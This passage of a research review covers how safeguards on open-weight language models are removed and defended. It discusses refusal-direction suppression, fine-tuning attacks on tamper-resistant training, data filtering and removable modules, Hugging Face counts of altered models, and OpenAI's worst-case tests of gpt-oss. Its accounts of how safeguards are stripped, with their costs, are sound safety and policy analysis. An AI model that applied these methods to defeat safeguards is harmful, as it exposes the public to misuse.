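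If M is 10,000 and the network has 32 matrices, adding 32 layers reduces M to its square root, 100, and adding 96 reduces it to its fourth root, 10. The defender can raise M further, but the attacker can respond by adding more layers, and the computing power this requires grows only in proportion to the size of the model. The defence still has some value because the attacker needs expertise and more computing power.

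The theorem covers defences that work by slowing down training. It may not cover SEAM, which aims to make the training destructive, and it does not imply that every kind of tamper resistance must fail. Rosati and colleagues conclude that future defences will have to rely on something other than slowing training down.

### What a higher cost is worth

If a determined attacker can always defeat a defence, the value of resistance depends on who is attacking and how much it adds to their costs. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that a defence does not have to withstand unlimited effort. An attacker willing to spend a large fraction of what it cost to pre-train the model could train their own model without safeguards. Resistance up to that point would remove most of the advantage a released model gives an attacker.

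In the retests, TAR fell far short of that point. Pre-training takes trillions of tokens, while Rosati and colleagues overcame TAR in 66 to 126 steps under most settings. As a rough illustration, Lermen and colleagues stripped the safeguards from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200, so a defence that made this seven times as expensive would still leave the cost below $1,400. Only one person has to pay it, because others can download the result. But TAR also reduces the model's general ability, which affects everyone who uses it.

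Tamirisa and colleagues also argue that developers have a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and that a model anyone can easily turn to dangerous uses might expose them to liability. They say a safeguard that makes misuse harder could help a developer meet that duty even if experts can defeat it.

Modest resistance is more worthwhile when nobody is trying to remove the safeguard. Rosati and colleagues distinguish motivated attackers from people who weaken a model by accident, such as a business whose training data contains a few harmful examples. Such a business will not keep repeating an attack until it works, or add layers to get around a defence. In these accidental cases, average results are informative, and the mild attacks in the AntiDote tests are realistic.

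Qi and colleagues suggest that developers state the limits of their claims as precisely as makers of safes do. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert using a specified set of common tools for 15 minutes. By the same standard, Rosati and colleagues' results would support a claim that TAR holds biology accuracy below 60% for about 60 steps of fine-tuning under the settings they tried. A publisher could then weigh that protection against the loss in general ability.

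## Experiments with models that never learned the dangerous material

TAR and most other defences against fine-tuning start from a model that has already learned the dangerous material. A developer can instead keep that material out of the pre-training data. Leaving out an adapter, suppressing a direction or subtracting a safety delta may then stop the model from refusing, but it doesn't reveal the material, because the weights don't contain it. The user would have to train the model on it, which takes suitable text as well as computing power.

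### Filtering biology out of pre-training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some with text related to biological threats and some without it. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens.

The filter has two stages. The first searches for specialist terms and passes any document with fewer than two, which cleared about 92% of the pre-training documents. A small classifier then assesses the remaining documents by their content. The whole filter used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

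The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the word list flagged. This removed 8.42% of the pre-training documents, including much harmless biology. Even so, O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects, reading comprehension or common sense.

The experiments measured dangerous knowledge with the WMDP biology questions, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on these, well above chance. They therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives. On that test, the filtered models did no better than chance.

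The filtered models then withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times what models with safeguards added after pre-training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that trains LoRA adapters to scramble the model's processing of harmful text.

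The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so computing power is not much of an obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run 100 training steps can run thousands, but they expect good training text to be harder to get. WMDP's documents and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they are only a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material. It is unknown how much of the dangerous material an attacker would need.

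### Information supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Models with circuit breaking did badly even with the abstract, so the two methods complement each other. But no defence or combination of defences they tested withstood fine-tuning together with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right text with a search tool can also read it without a model, which limits how much the model adds.

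In another experiment, mixing false information about biological threats into the training data failed to suppress knowledge of those threats. It often raised the filtered models' test scores, perhaps because the false documents still made the models more familiar with biology.

### Filtering in larger models

Filtering seems to work better as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a news article could lose its passage about a disease and keep the rest. With token filtering, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Both effects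 grew with model size. This matters because Dombrowski and colleagues found that refusals hide a greater amount of dangerous knowledge in larger models.

Rathi and Radford also measured how much medical text each 1.8-billion-parameter model needed to reach the unfiltered model's level. The token-filtered model needed 13 times as much as the model treated with RMU, a common unlearning method that pushes a trained model's activations on the unwanted subject towards a random direction. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much as the RMU model.

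A developer can also use the discarded documents as negative examples. In November 2026, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed the most medical documents, which made up a fifth of the tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made a sample of the removed text less probable. In simplified form, with weights θ, learning rate η and strength c:

ordinary step: θ → θ − η × (gradient of the loss on retained text)

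suppression step: θ → θ + cη × (gradient of the loss on medical text)

The table shows how much medical text then brought their largest models, with about one billion parameters, to the unfiltered model's level.

| Method | Medical text needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million tokens |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million tokens |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million tokens |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million tokens |

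Suppression multiplied the required text by 20 in this model and by 3 in a model one-ninth the size. But 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the model's pre-training data.

This result is not directly comparable with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* because the two papers used different measures. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical articles, which can improve as the model learns their style as well as their facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to specialist questions. In a longer attack, the model trained with suppression stayed worse at medical questions than the model with document filtering alone, but ended at the same level as the token-filtered model.

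### Teaching refusal during pre-training

Some developers use pre-training data to shape how a model behaves rather than what it knows. One recipe, safety pretraining, keeps only text that a classifier rates as safe and rewrites unsafe passages as educational or cautionary ones. It also adds tags that mark harmful content, and dialogues in which the model refuses. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) compared six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with different parts of this recipe. They gave each version 50 harmful requests before and after suppressing its refusal direction.

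| Pre-training data | Refusals after suppression |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered mix | Fell |
| Safe text only | Fell |
| Safe and rewritten text | Fell sharply from the highest starting level |
| Safe and rewritten text, with tags | Changed little |
| Safe and rewritten text, with refusals | Fell less |
| Safe and rewritten text, with both | Changed least |

Filtering out unsafe text did not by itself make refusals durable. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that training on refusals alone is fragile, but none of their six versions used refusal training alone, and adding refusals to the rewritten text helped.

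The attack may also have been weak. It caused no loss of refusals in a Qwen3 model, whereas Halloran removed most of Qwen3-4B's refusals by suppressing a direction. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found that tampering without training also weakened SafeLM, a safety-pretrained model. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model from the safety pretraining project had no consistent advantage over unfiltered models in resisting fine-tuning.

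The experiments suggest why filtering training data works for biology but not for behaviour. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of the training documents, so a filter can remove most of the sources. Willingness to comply with a harmful request requires no precise knowledge, and a model can pick it up from many kinds of text.

A developer can still teach a filtered model to refuse. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions, the token-filtered model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A user could presumably remove these refusals like any others, but the model would still lack the medical knowledge.

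### Putting the hazard in the removable part

Filters miss some dangerous material, and the model learns from it. Another approach trains the model on all the data but steers the dangerous knowledge into one part of the network, which the publisher deletes before release. This reverses the arrangement in Apple's safety adapters, since the detachable part contains the hazard instead of the safeguard.

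*Gradient Routing* (2024) describes an early version in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Training tied 20 virology-related tokens to 80 reserved units in each of eight layers. After those units were deleted and the model was retrained on virology text, its loss was still 0.182 higher on text about dangerous biology, compared with 0.032 higher on general text.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed this into selective gradient masking in work with Anthropic. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer for biology, and trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia. The treatment of each article depended on its label:

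| Article | Reserved part while the model reads it | Weights that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | On | Reserved part only |
| Labelled as another subject | Off | Everything else |
| Unlabelled | On | All |

If a biology article would change a reserved weight by 0.2 and an unreserved weight by 0.3, training makes the first change and cancels the second. After training, the publisher sets the reserved weights to zero.

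Knowledge from unlabelled biology text also tends to end up in the reserved part, because that part already handles the subject. Shilov and colleagues measured this by trying to remove Spanish from a smaller bilingual model. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it.

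They then retrained the Wikipedia models on biology until each matched a model trained without any safeguard.

| Method | Biology text needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

Masking matched the strict filter while letting the model learn from articles on medicine and chemistry. It needed 5–6% more computation to reach the same general ability. This slight general weakness may explain part of its durability, since among models that started with equal general ability, masking's lead over the milder filter disappeared late in retraining.

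*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) extended the idea to models with up to five billion parameters. Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language each had a removable module. A model's score on a subject was the share of ordinary training that would produce the same performance, so 1 means full ability. When half the training data had no labels, an 800-million-parameter model scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for a model trained on filtered data. When all the data had labels, the two methods scored about the same at every model size. The paper's retraining test used only about half a million tokens, far fewer than a determined attacker could use.

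An ordinary LoRA adapter did about as well when the labels were complete. Roland and colleagues trained a backbone on general text, froze it, and trained a separate adapter on each sensitive subject. Removing the virology adapter leaves a backbone that was never trained on virology.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

These methods require pre-training a new model. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead modified three finished mixture-of-experts models. In this design, each layer has many parallel feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. They added eight experts to every layer and trained each model so that hazardous text changed only the new experts and general text changed only the old ones. They then deleted the new experts and applied light unlearning to what remained.

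The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. The last two columns give the results after 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning on text without life science.

| Model | Original | After removal | Removal, then fine-tuning | RMU, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83.2% | 32.4% | 42.8% | 78.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 78.9% | 33.6% | 41.3% | 60.8% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 29.6% | 55.0% | 82.0% |

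These models are much larger than the others in this line of work, but the last two columns are not a fair test of tampering. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the full model with the new experts in place, which could absorb hazardous knowledge, and then deleted those experts. A developer can do this before release, but someone who downloads the finished model does not have those experts, so any further training changes the weights that remain.

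The removal also relied partly on unlearning. In Intern-S2, deleting the experts lowered accuracy only from 79.4% to 64.3%, and unlearning caused the rest of the drop. This may help explain why that model recovered the most.

### Where the harmful and the useful overlap

Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering has a lasting effect when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets a niche topic or a simple tendency such as toxicity. The details of the filter also matter. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss proved ineffective, though OpenAI has not published enough about the filter to explain why. A developer may discover such a failure only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to train the model again.

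Removing a field also weakens a model in related fields. In Jin and colleagues' models, the biology and health subjects accounted for 57–75% of the drop in the MMLU score after biology removal, though they make up only 15% of the questions. A publisher might accept a model that is weaker at medicine, but the choice is harder for cybersecurity. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill whether the aim is to exploit it or to fix it, and that skill draws on general programming ability. Casper and colleagues list separating attack from defence as an open problem.

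Removing cybersecurity knowledge reduced Qwen3.5's accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions from 57.6% to 28.2%, and its MMLU accuracy by less than two points. But the WMDP questions are multiple-choice, and a model that fails them may still be able to analyse code. In Gemma 4, the same procedure lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 71.4% to 53.6%, although later fine-tuning reversed most of this drop.

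Like redundant refusals, these methods help only if the publisher applies them before the first release and keeps the full model and the deleted part private.

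## Observation of models after release

People have been downloading generative models with removable safeguards since at least 2022, so there is now some evidence of what they do with these models. The clearest early case is an image generator.

### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

In August 2022, Stability AI published Stable Diffusion, a model that turns text into images, and a separate classifier that checked each finished image. This safety checker had no documentation. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the code what it did.

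The checker used CLIP, an OpenAI model that represents images and text as vectors in the same space. It compared the vector v of a new image with 17 stored vectors c, each standing for an unwanted concept with its own threshold t. It blacked out the image if any similarity was too high:

cos(v, c_k) > t_k for at least one k from 1 to 17

Three more vectors represented depictions of children. If an image was close to one of these, the checker lowered the thresholds for the other concepts. In a hypothetical example, an image with a similarity of 0.21 to a concept is allowed at a threshold of 0.22 but is flagged when the threshold is lowered to 0.20.

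The published files contained the 17 vectors but not the words they encoded. Rando and colleagues recovered the words and found that all of them concerned nudity or sex, so the checker did not check for violence or gore. It also missed some sexual images, and it blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit but none when Joe Biden took Trump's place.

The checker received only the finished image, so leaving it out stopped images from being blacked out but did not change the generator. Stability AI had already run the model without the checker, which it added only three days before the public release. It is hard to establish how many users left the checker out, because doing so creates no new model to upload.

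The same would be true of a language model with a detachable adapter. Public counts of altered models mostly record changes to weights, so they miss the easiest removals.

### Counts of altered language models

Most counts of models with safeguards removed come from Hugging Face, the main site for publishing open-weight models. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched the site's model names, tags and descriptions for words that signal that safeguards have been removed. By 9 September 2025 the search had found 8,608 repositories, which usually hold one model each, with 43.1 million recorded downloads in total. The search words included "role-play", so the count may include models whose refusal behavior nobody had changed.

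*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found more models in an earlier period: 11,598, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. That implies about 179 million downloads, four times Sokhansanj's total. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) used an AI classifier to sort search results and counted compressed copies and some datasets as well as models. Two news reports give narrower counts based on labels: *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), by the US broadcaster NPR and carried by WYSU, and Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026), for the news site Transformer.

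| Source | Period | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | To March 2025 | Models identified as uncensored | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | To September 2025 | Repositories matching search words | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Altered models, copies, merged models and datasets | 12,360 |
| WYSU | May 2026 | Models labelled as having the refusal direction suppressed | Over 6,000 |
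| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with any of three labels for removed safeguards | Over 6,500 |

The numbers do not rise steadily over time, so they reflect the definitions used at least as much as growth. WYSU gives a comparable figure of about 600 for 2024, which is a better sign of growth.

Altered models are a small share of the models on Hugging Face. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found 2,669,509 public model repositories there on 28 February 2026. The 12,360 in the broadest count of altered models would be about 0.5% of that total. The 43.1 million downloads that Sokhansanj recorded are only slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

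A label does not guarantee that a model will comply with every request. Sokhansanj tested 20 altered models and five unaltered ones with 50 unsafe requests. On average, the altered models complied, fully or partly, with 80.0% of the requests, and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. Some altered models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as ones with 70 billion. Compliance rates do not measure how useful the answers were, however, and Dombrowski and colleagues found that larger models can provide more dangerous knowledge once their refusals are removed.

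### How people remove the safeguards

Suppressing the refusal direction now seems to be the most common method of removing safeguards. WYSU cites a finding by NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium supported by the US government, that more models on Hugging Face had been altered this way than by other methods. This makes the retests of tamper-resistant training more worrying, because SEAM, which like TAR was designed to withstand fine-tuning, gave little protection against suppression.

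Removal became much easier in November 2025, when a developer released a tool that automates it. According to WYSU, removal can now take as little as a few minutes. 10a Labs counted about 89 newly altered models a month in the 22 months before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. A little over half of the later models were made with the tool. The rest, roughly 155 a month, were made by other means, so production was also growing without the tool, though more slowly.

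About two-fifths of the altered models in this count have between three and eight billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop or a consumer graphics card. People also alter far stronger models. In November 2026, Stokel-Walker found stripped versions of two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1, on Hugging Face.

Observing models after release could in principle show which ones resist tampering. Sokhansanj noticed that the Phi models' share of altered models fell from 3.5% to 1.4% after March 2025, and suggests that the safeguards on these Microsoft models may be harder to remove. A Phi model also ranked first in *TamperTest*. But people may have been less interested in altering Phi, and upload counts cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

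### Copies that outlast the original

Of the 12,360 repositories, 10a Labs identified 3,471 as original models and 8,164 as compressed copies, which other users make so that a model fits on ordinary hardware. That is an average of 2.4 copies per original, but one producer's 192 models account for about 1,800 of the copies. Without that producer, the average is about 1.9.

The people who alter models are usually not the ones who publish copies of them. At least 1,055 accounts published altered models and at least 1,011 published copies, but only 24% of the producers did both. Three accounts made 52% of all the copies. Taking down an original therefore does little to make a model unavailable. 10a Labs considers copying the tightest bottleneck in the supply.

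One of the three large copiers has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 repositories. 10a Labs reports that other copies of those models are still circulating. Even action against all three copiers might have only a temporary effect, because much of the copying is automated and other accounts could take it over.

### What the counts say about users and harm

Download counts measure distribution better than use. Sokhansanj explains that Hugging Face publishes no per-user figures, and that someone who rents a new computer for each session may download the same model every time. Download counts can also understate the number of users, since one downloaded copy can serve many people. Sokhansanj had no download figures for 9.7% of the repositories.

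Developers cannot see what people ask a model on a private computer, but some of these computers can be found over the internet. Over 293 days, *Silent Brothers*, a joint project of SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,000 publicly reachable machines running open models. Nearly half were set up to let a model run code or operate other systems. The scan shows how widely people run models without a provider's monitoring, but not how many of those models are altered.

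Published software gives a little more information about what people use altered models for. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend an altered model. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%, followed by cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs, at 16% each. A classifier labelled 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious.

That share is uncertain because nobody checked the classifier's decisions by hand. The category is also broad, including hacking, fraud and any other content that specifically exploits missing safeguards. Only nine of the applications were dedicated malware generators. Published code is also not evidence that anyone runs it. The applications had about 11,600 GitHub stars, which work like bookmarks, or about seven each.

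Direct reports of misuse are mostly anecdotes. WYSU describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research a bombing, and a user of a cybercrime forum who recommended the automated tool to someone planning scam calls. Both show intent, but neither establishes that an altered model helped anyone complete a crime.

*Malla* (2024), an earlier study of criminal services built on language models, found that sellers often repackaged uncensored models. The most effective of these models at writing malicious code and phishing messages were two older OpenAI models that customers accessed through an API, rather than downloadable ones.

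To estimate the harm from removed safeguards, researchers would have to know what people who use the modified models could have done instead with a search engine, a jailbroken closed model or an open model they had altered themselves. None of the counts includes this comparison.

### Platform rules and paid access

Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It does not ban altered models as such, and a model that no longer refuses requests was not necessarily designed for any of these purposes. Stokel-Walker reports that in early October 2026 the site removed one altered model whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Others with similar descriptions stayed up, and the company did not answer questions about the difference in treatment.

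The site can also attach a warning to a model's page. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, 16.5% of the uncensored models carried a notice that they were not suitable for all audiences. A notice may help people who come across a model by accident, but it does not stop anyone from downloading it.

Companies as well as hobbyists supply uncensored models. 10a Labs describes a company that sells API access to many models, both mainstream and uncensored. The company commissioned an altered model from a well-known hobbyist producer, and other users then made 73 copies of it. Selling access to uncensored models seems to have been unusual in 2025, when Sokhansanj found only one among 529 models on a large service that sells access to models from many providers.

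A company that sells an altered model this way could still monitor its customers and close their accounts, like any other provider that runs a model on its own computers.

### OpenAI's tests before releasing gpt-oss

A publisher who expects others to remove a model's safeguards can remove them first and measure what the model can then do. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an expert attacker who had at least a million dollars to spend on computing but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

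Wallace and colleagues produced a version of gpt-oss-120b that refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general ability. They then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. They mainly compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

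On four internal biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and scored lower on the other three. In tests with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, with web browsing. Testing only the released version can mislead. That version scored zero on a set of questions about biological threats because it declined to answer them, while the altered version did better than human experts.

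In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The original model had never refused these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. No version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI reports in its model card that its internal safety group concluded the altered model did not reach the High level in either field.

The experiment also helps explain doubts about OpenAI's data filtering. The company had cut several biology datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss, but not for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from o4-mini too and found that the two models did about equally well in biology. Halving some of the data is much milder than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, so this result is not evidence against stricter filters.

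Wallace and colleagues gave no extra training to the other open models, so their comparison overstates how much gpt-oss adds to what was already available. But their training sets were fairly small and their software tools simple, so the tests may also understate what a real attacker could get out of gpt-oss.

OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss partly because it added little to the risk from existing open models. Wallace and colleagues recommend also judging the absolute level of risk, because small increases can add up. If ten releases in a row each raised the best open model's score on a dangerous task by two points, no single release would look important, but together they would add 20 points. They also expect that even small open models could reach the High level if progress continues, so the result for gpt-oss does not replace tests of later models.

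*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must include malicious fine-tuning. Practice in mid-2025 was uneven. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) criticises Meta for releasing its most advanced open-weight models without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework, and Mistral for publishing a framework for moderating inputs but no further capability tests.

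Outsiders can also run such tests, because they have the weights. In September 2026 Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 and found that it wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, according to Stokel-Walker. In separate tests, Anthropic removed the model's safeguards, and the model then complied with every harmful request. Anthropic competes with the makers of open models, but others can check its results on the same weights.

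### What removability implies for release

Few people dispute that users can remove safeguards from open-weight models, but there is disagreement about what publishers and governments should do about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes no policy recommendations, but it describes a dilemma for governments that applies here. Acting early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave the public exposed. Waiting is riskier with open weights because a publisher cannot take them back once the evidence arrives.

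Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting the release of weights addresses the wrong problem. Qi, Zeng and colleagues used a handful of examples to remove refusals from both an open Llama model and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. For the latter, they used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service and paid less than $0.20. If the weakness lies in fine-tuning, a ban on publishing weights leaves every hosted fine-tuning service exposed.

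Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, reply that a provider can detect such an attack and revoke the customer's access, neither of which is possible with downloaded weights. They are right that a provider has more control after discovery, since it can delete a stripped model from its own servers, while users copy a stripped open model to other accounts. But the provider first has to notice the problem by testing the models its customers fine-tune. Gomes's argument is therefore a good reason to supervise hosted fine-tuning, but a weaker reason to treat the risks of hosted and open models as equal.

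Gomes also warns that restrictions would push users towards foreign providers and unsupervised channels. The main evidence is the smuggling of AI chips under US export controls. This is only an analogy, since a chip is much harder to copy than a file. A restriction in one country would still leave many models available. In 10a Labs' count, 38% of the altered models came from Chinese originals and 57% from Western ones.

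As an alternative, Gomes proposes hardware safeguards, such as chips that can prove what they are running. These could help with large models in data centres but would help less with the small models that people alter most often, because those already run on ordinary laptops without such chips.

Open weights have benefits that a restriction would reduce. Gomes cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, 30 of which offer the graphics processors that AI needs. Elsewhere, a small downloaded model may be the only one that an organisation can adapt and run without sending its data abroad. Toh and Jain, who oppose publishing the most capable models, also count private use, work on neglected languages and independent auditing among the benefits. Safety research depends on open weights too, because researchers outside the companies needed access to activations to find the refusal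 direction and to test defences against its suppression.

Some people have good reasons to want a model that does not refuse. WYSU mentions cybersecurity research, police simulations of terrorist attacks, and users' complaints that chatbots refuse innocent requests. Hardening a model can add to those complaints. The fail-closed models that Coalson and Hong trained refused about a fifth of harmless requests that looked suspicious. But removing every refusal is a crude remedy because it also removes the justified ones.

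The developer of the automated tool told NPR that a few companies should not decide what is acceptable, and that keeping unrestricted models for the powerful would entrench their power. Andy Arditi, whose work on the refusal direction made such tools possible, told Transformer that he feels "a bit torn" about altered models.

Several proposals fall between full release and no release. Özcan and colleagues would make openness depend on evidence that a model's risks are manageable. Toh and Jain would sort models into three tiers, with open weights for those meant for learning, more conditions for those used in research and development, and only supervised access to the most capable. Both schemes need wide agreement to work because, as Özcan and colleagues note, one company can publish what another considers too dangerous to release.

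A company also gains little time by withholding its own weights. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, advanced open-weight models tend to trail the leading closed ones by only several months. The lag may differ between fields, but if it is similar in cybersecurity, companies have only several months to find and repair flaws in their software with closed models before attackers can download a model of similar ability and remove its safeguards.
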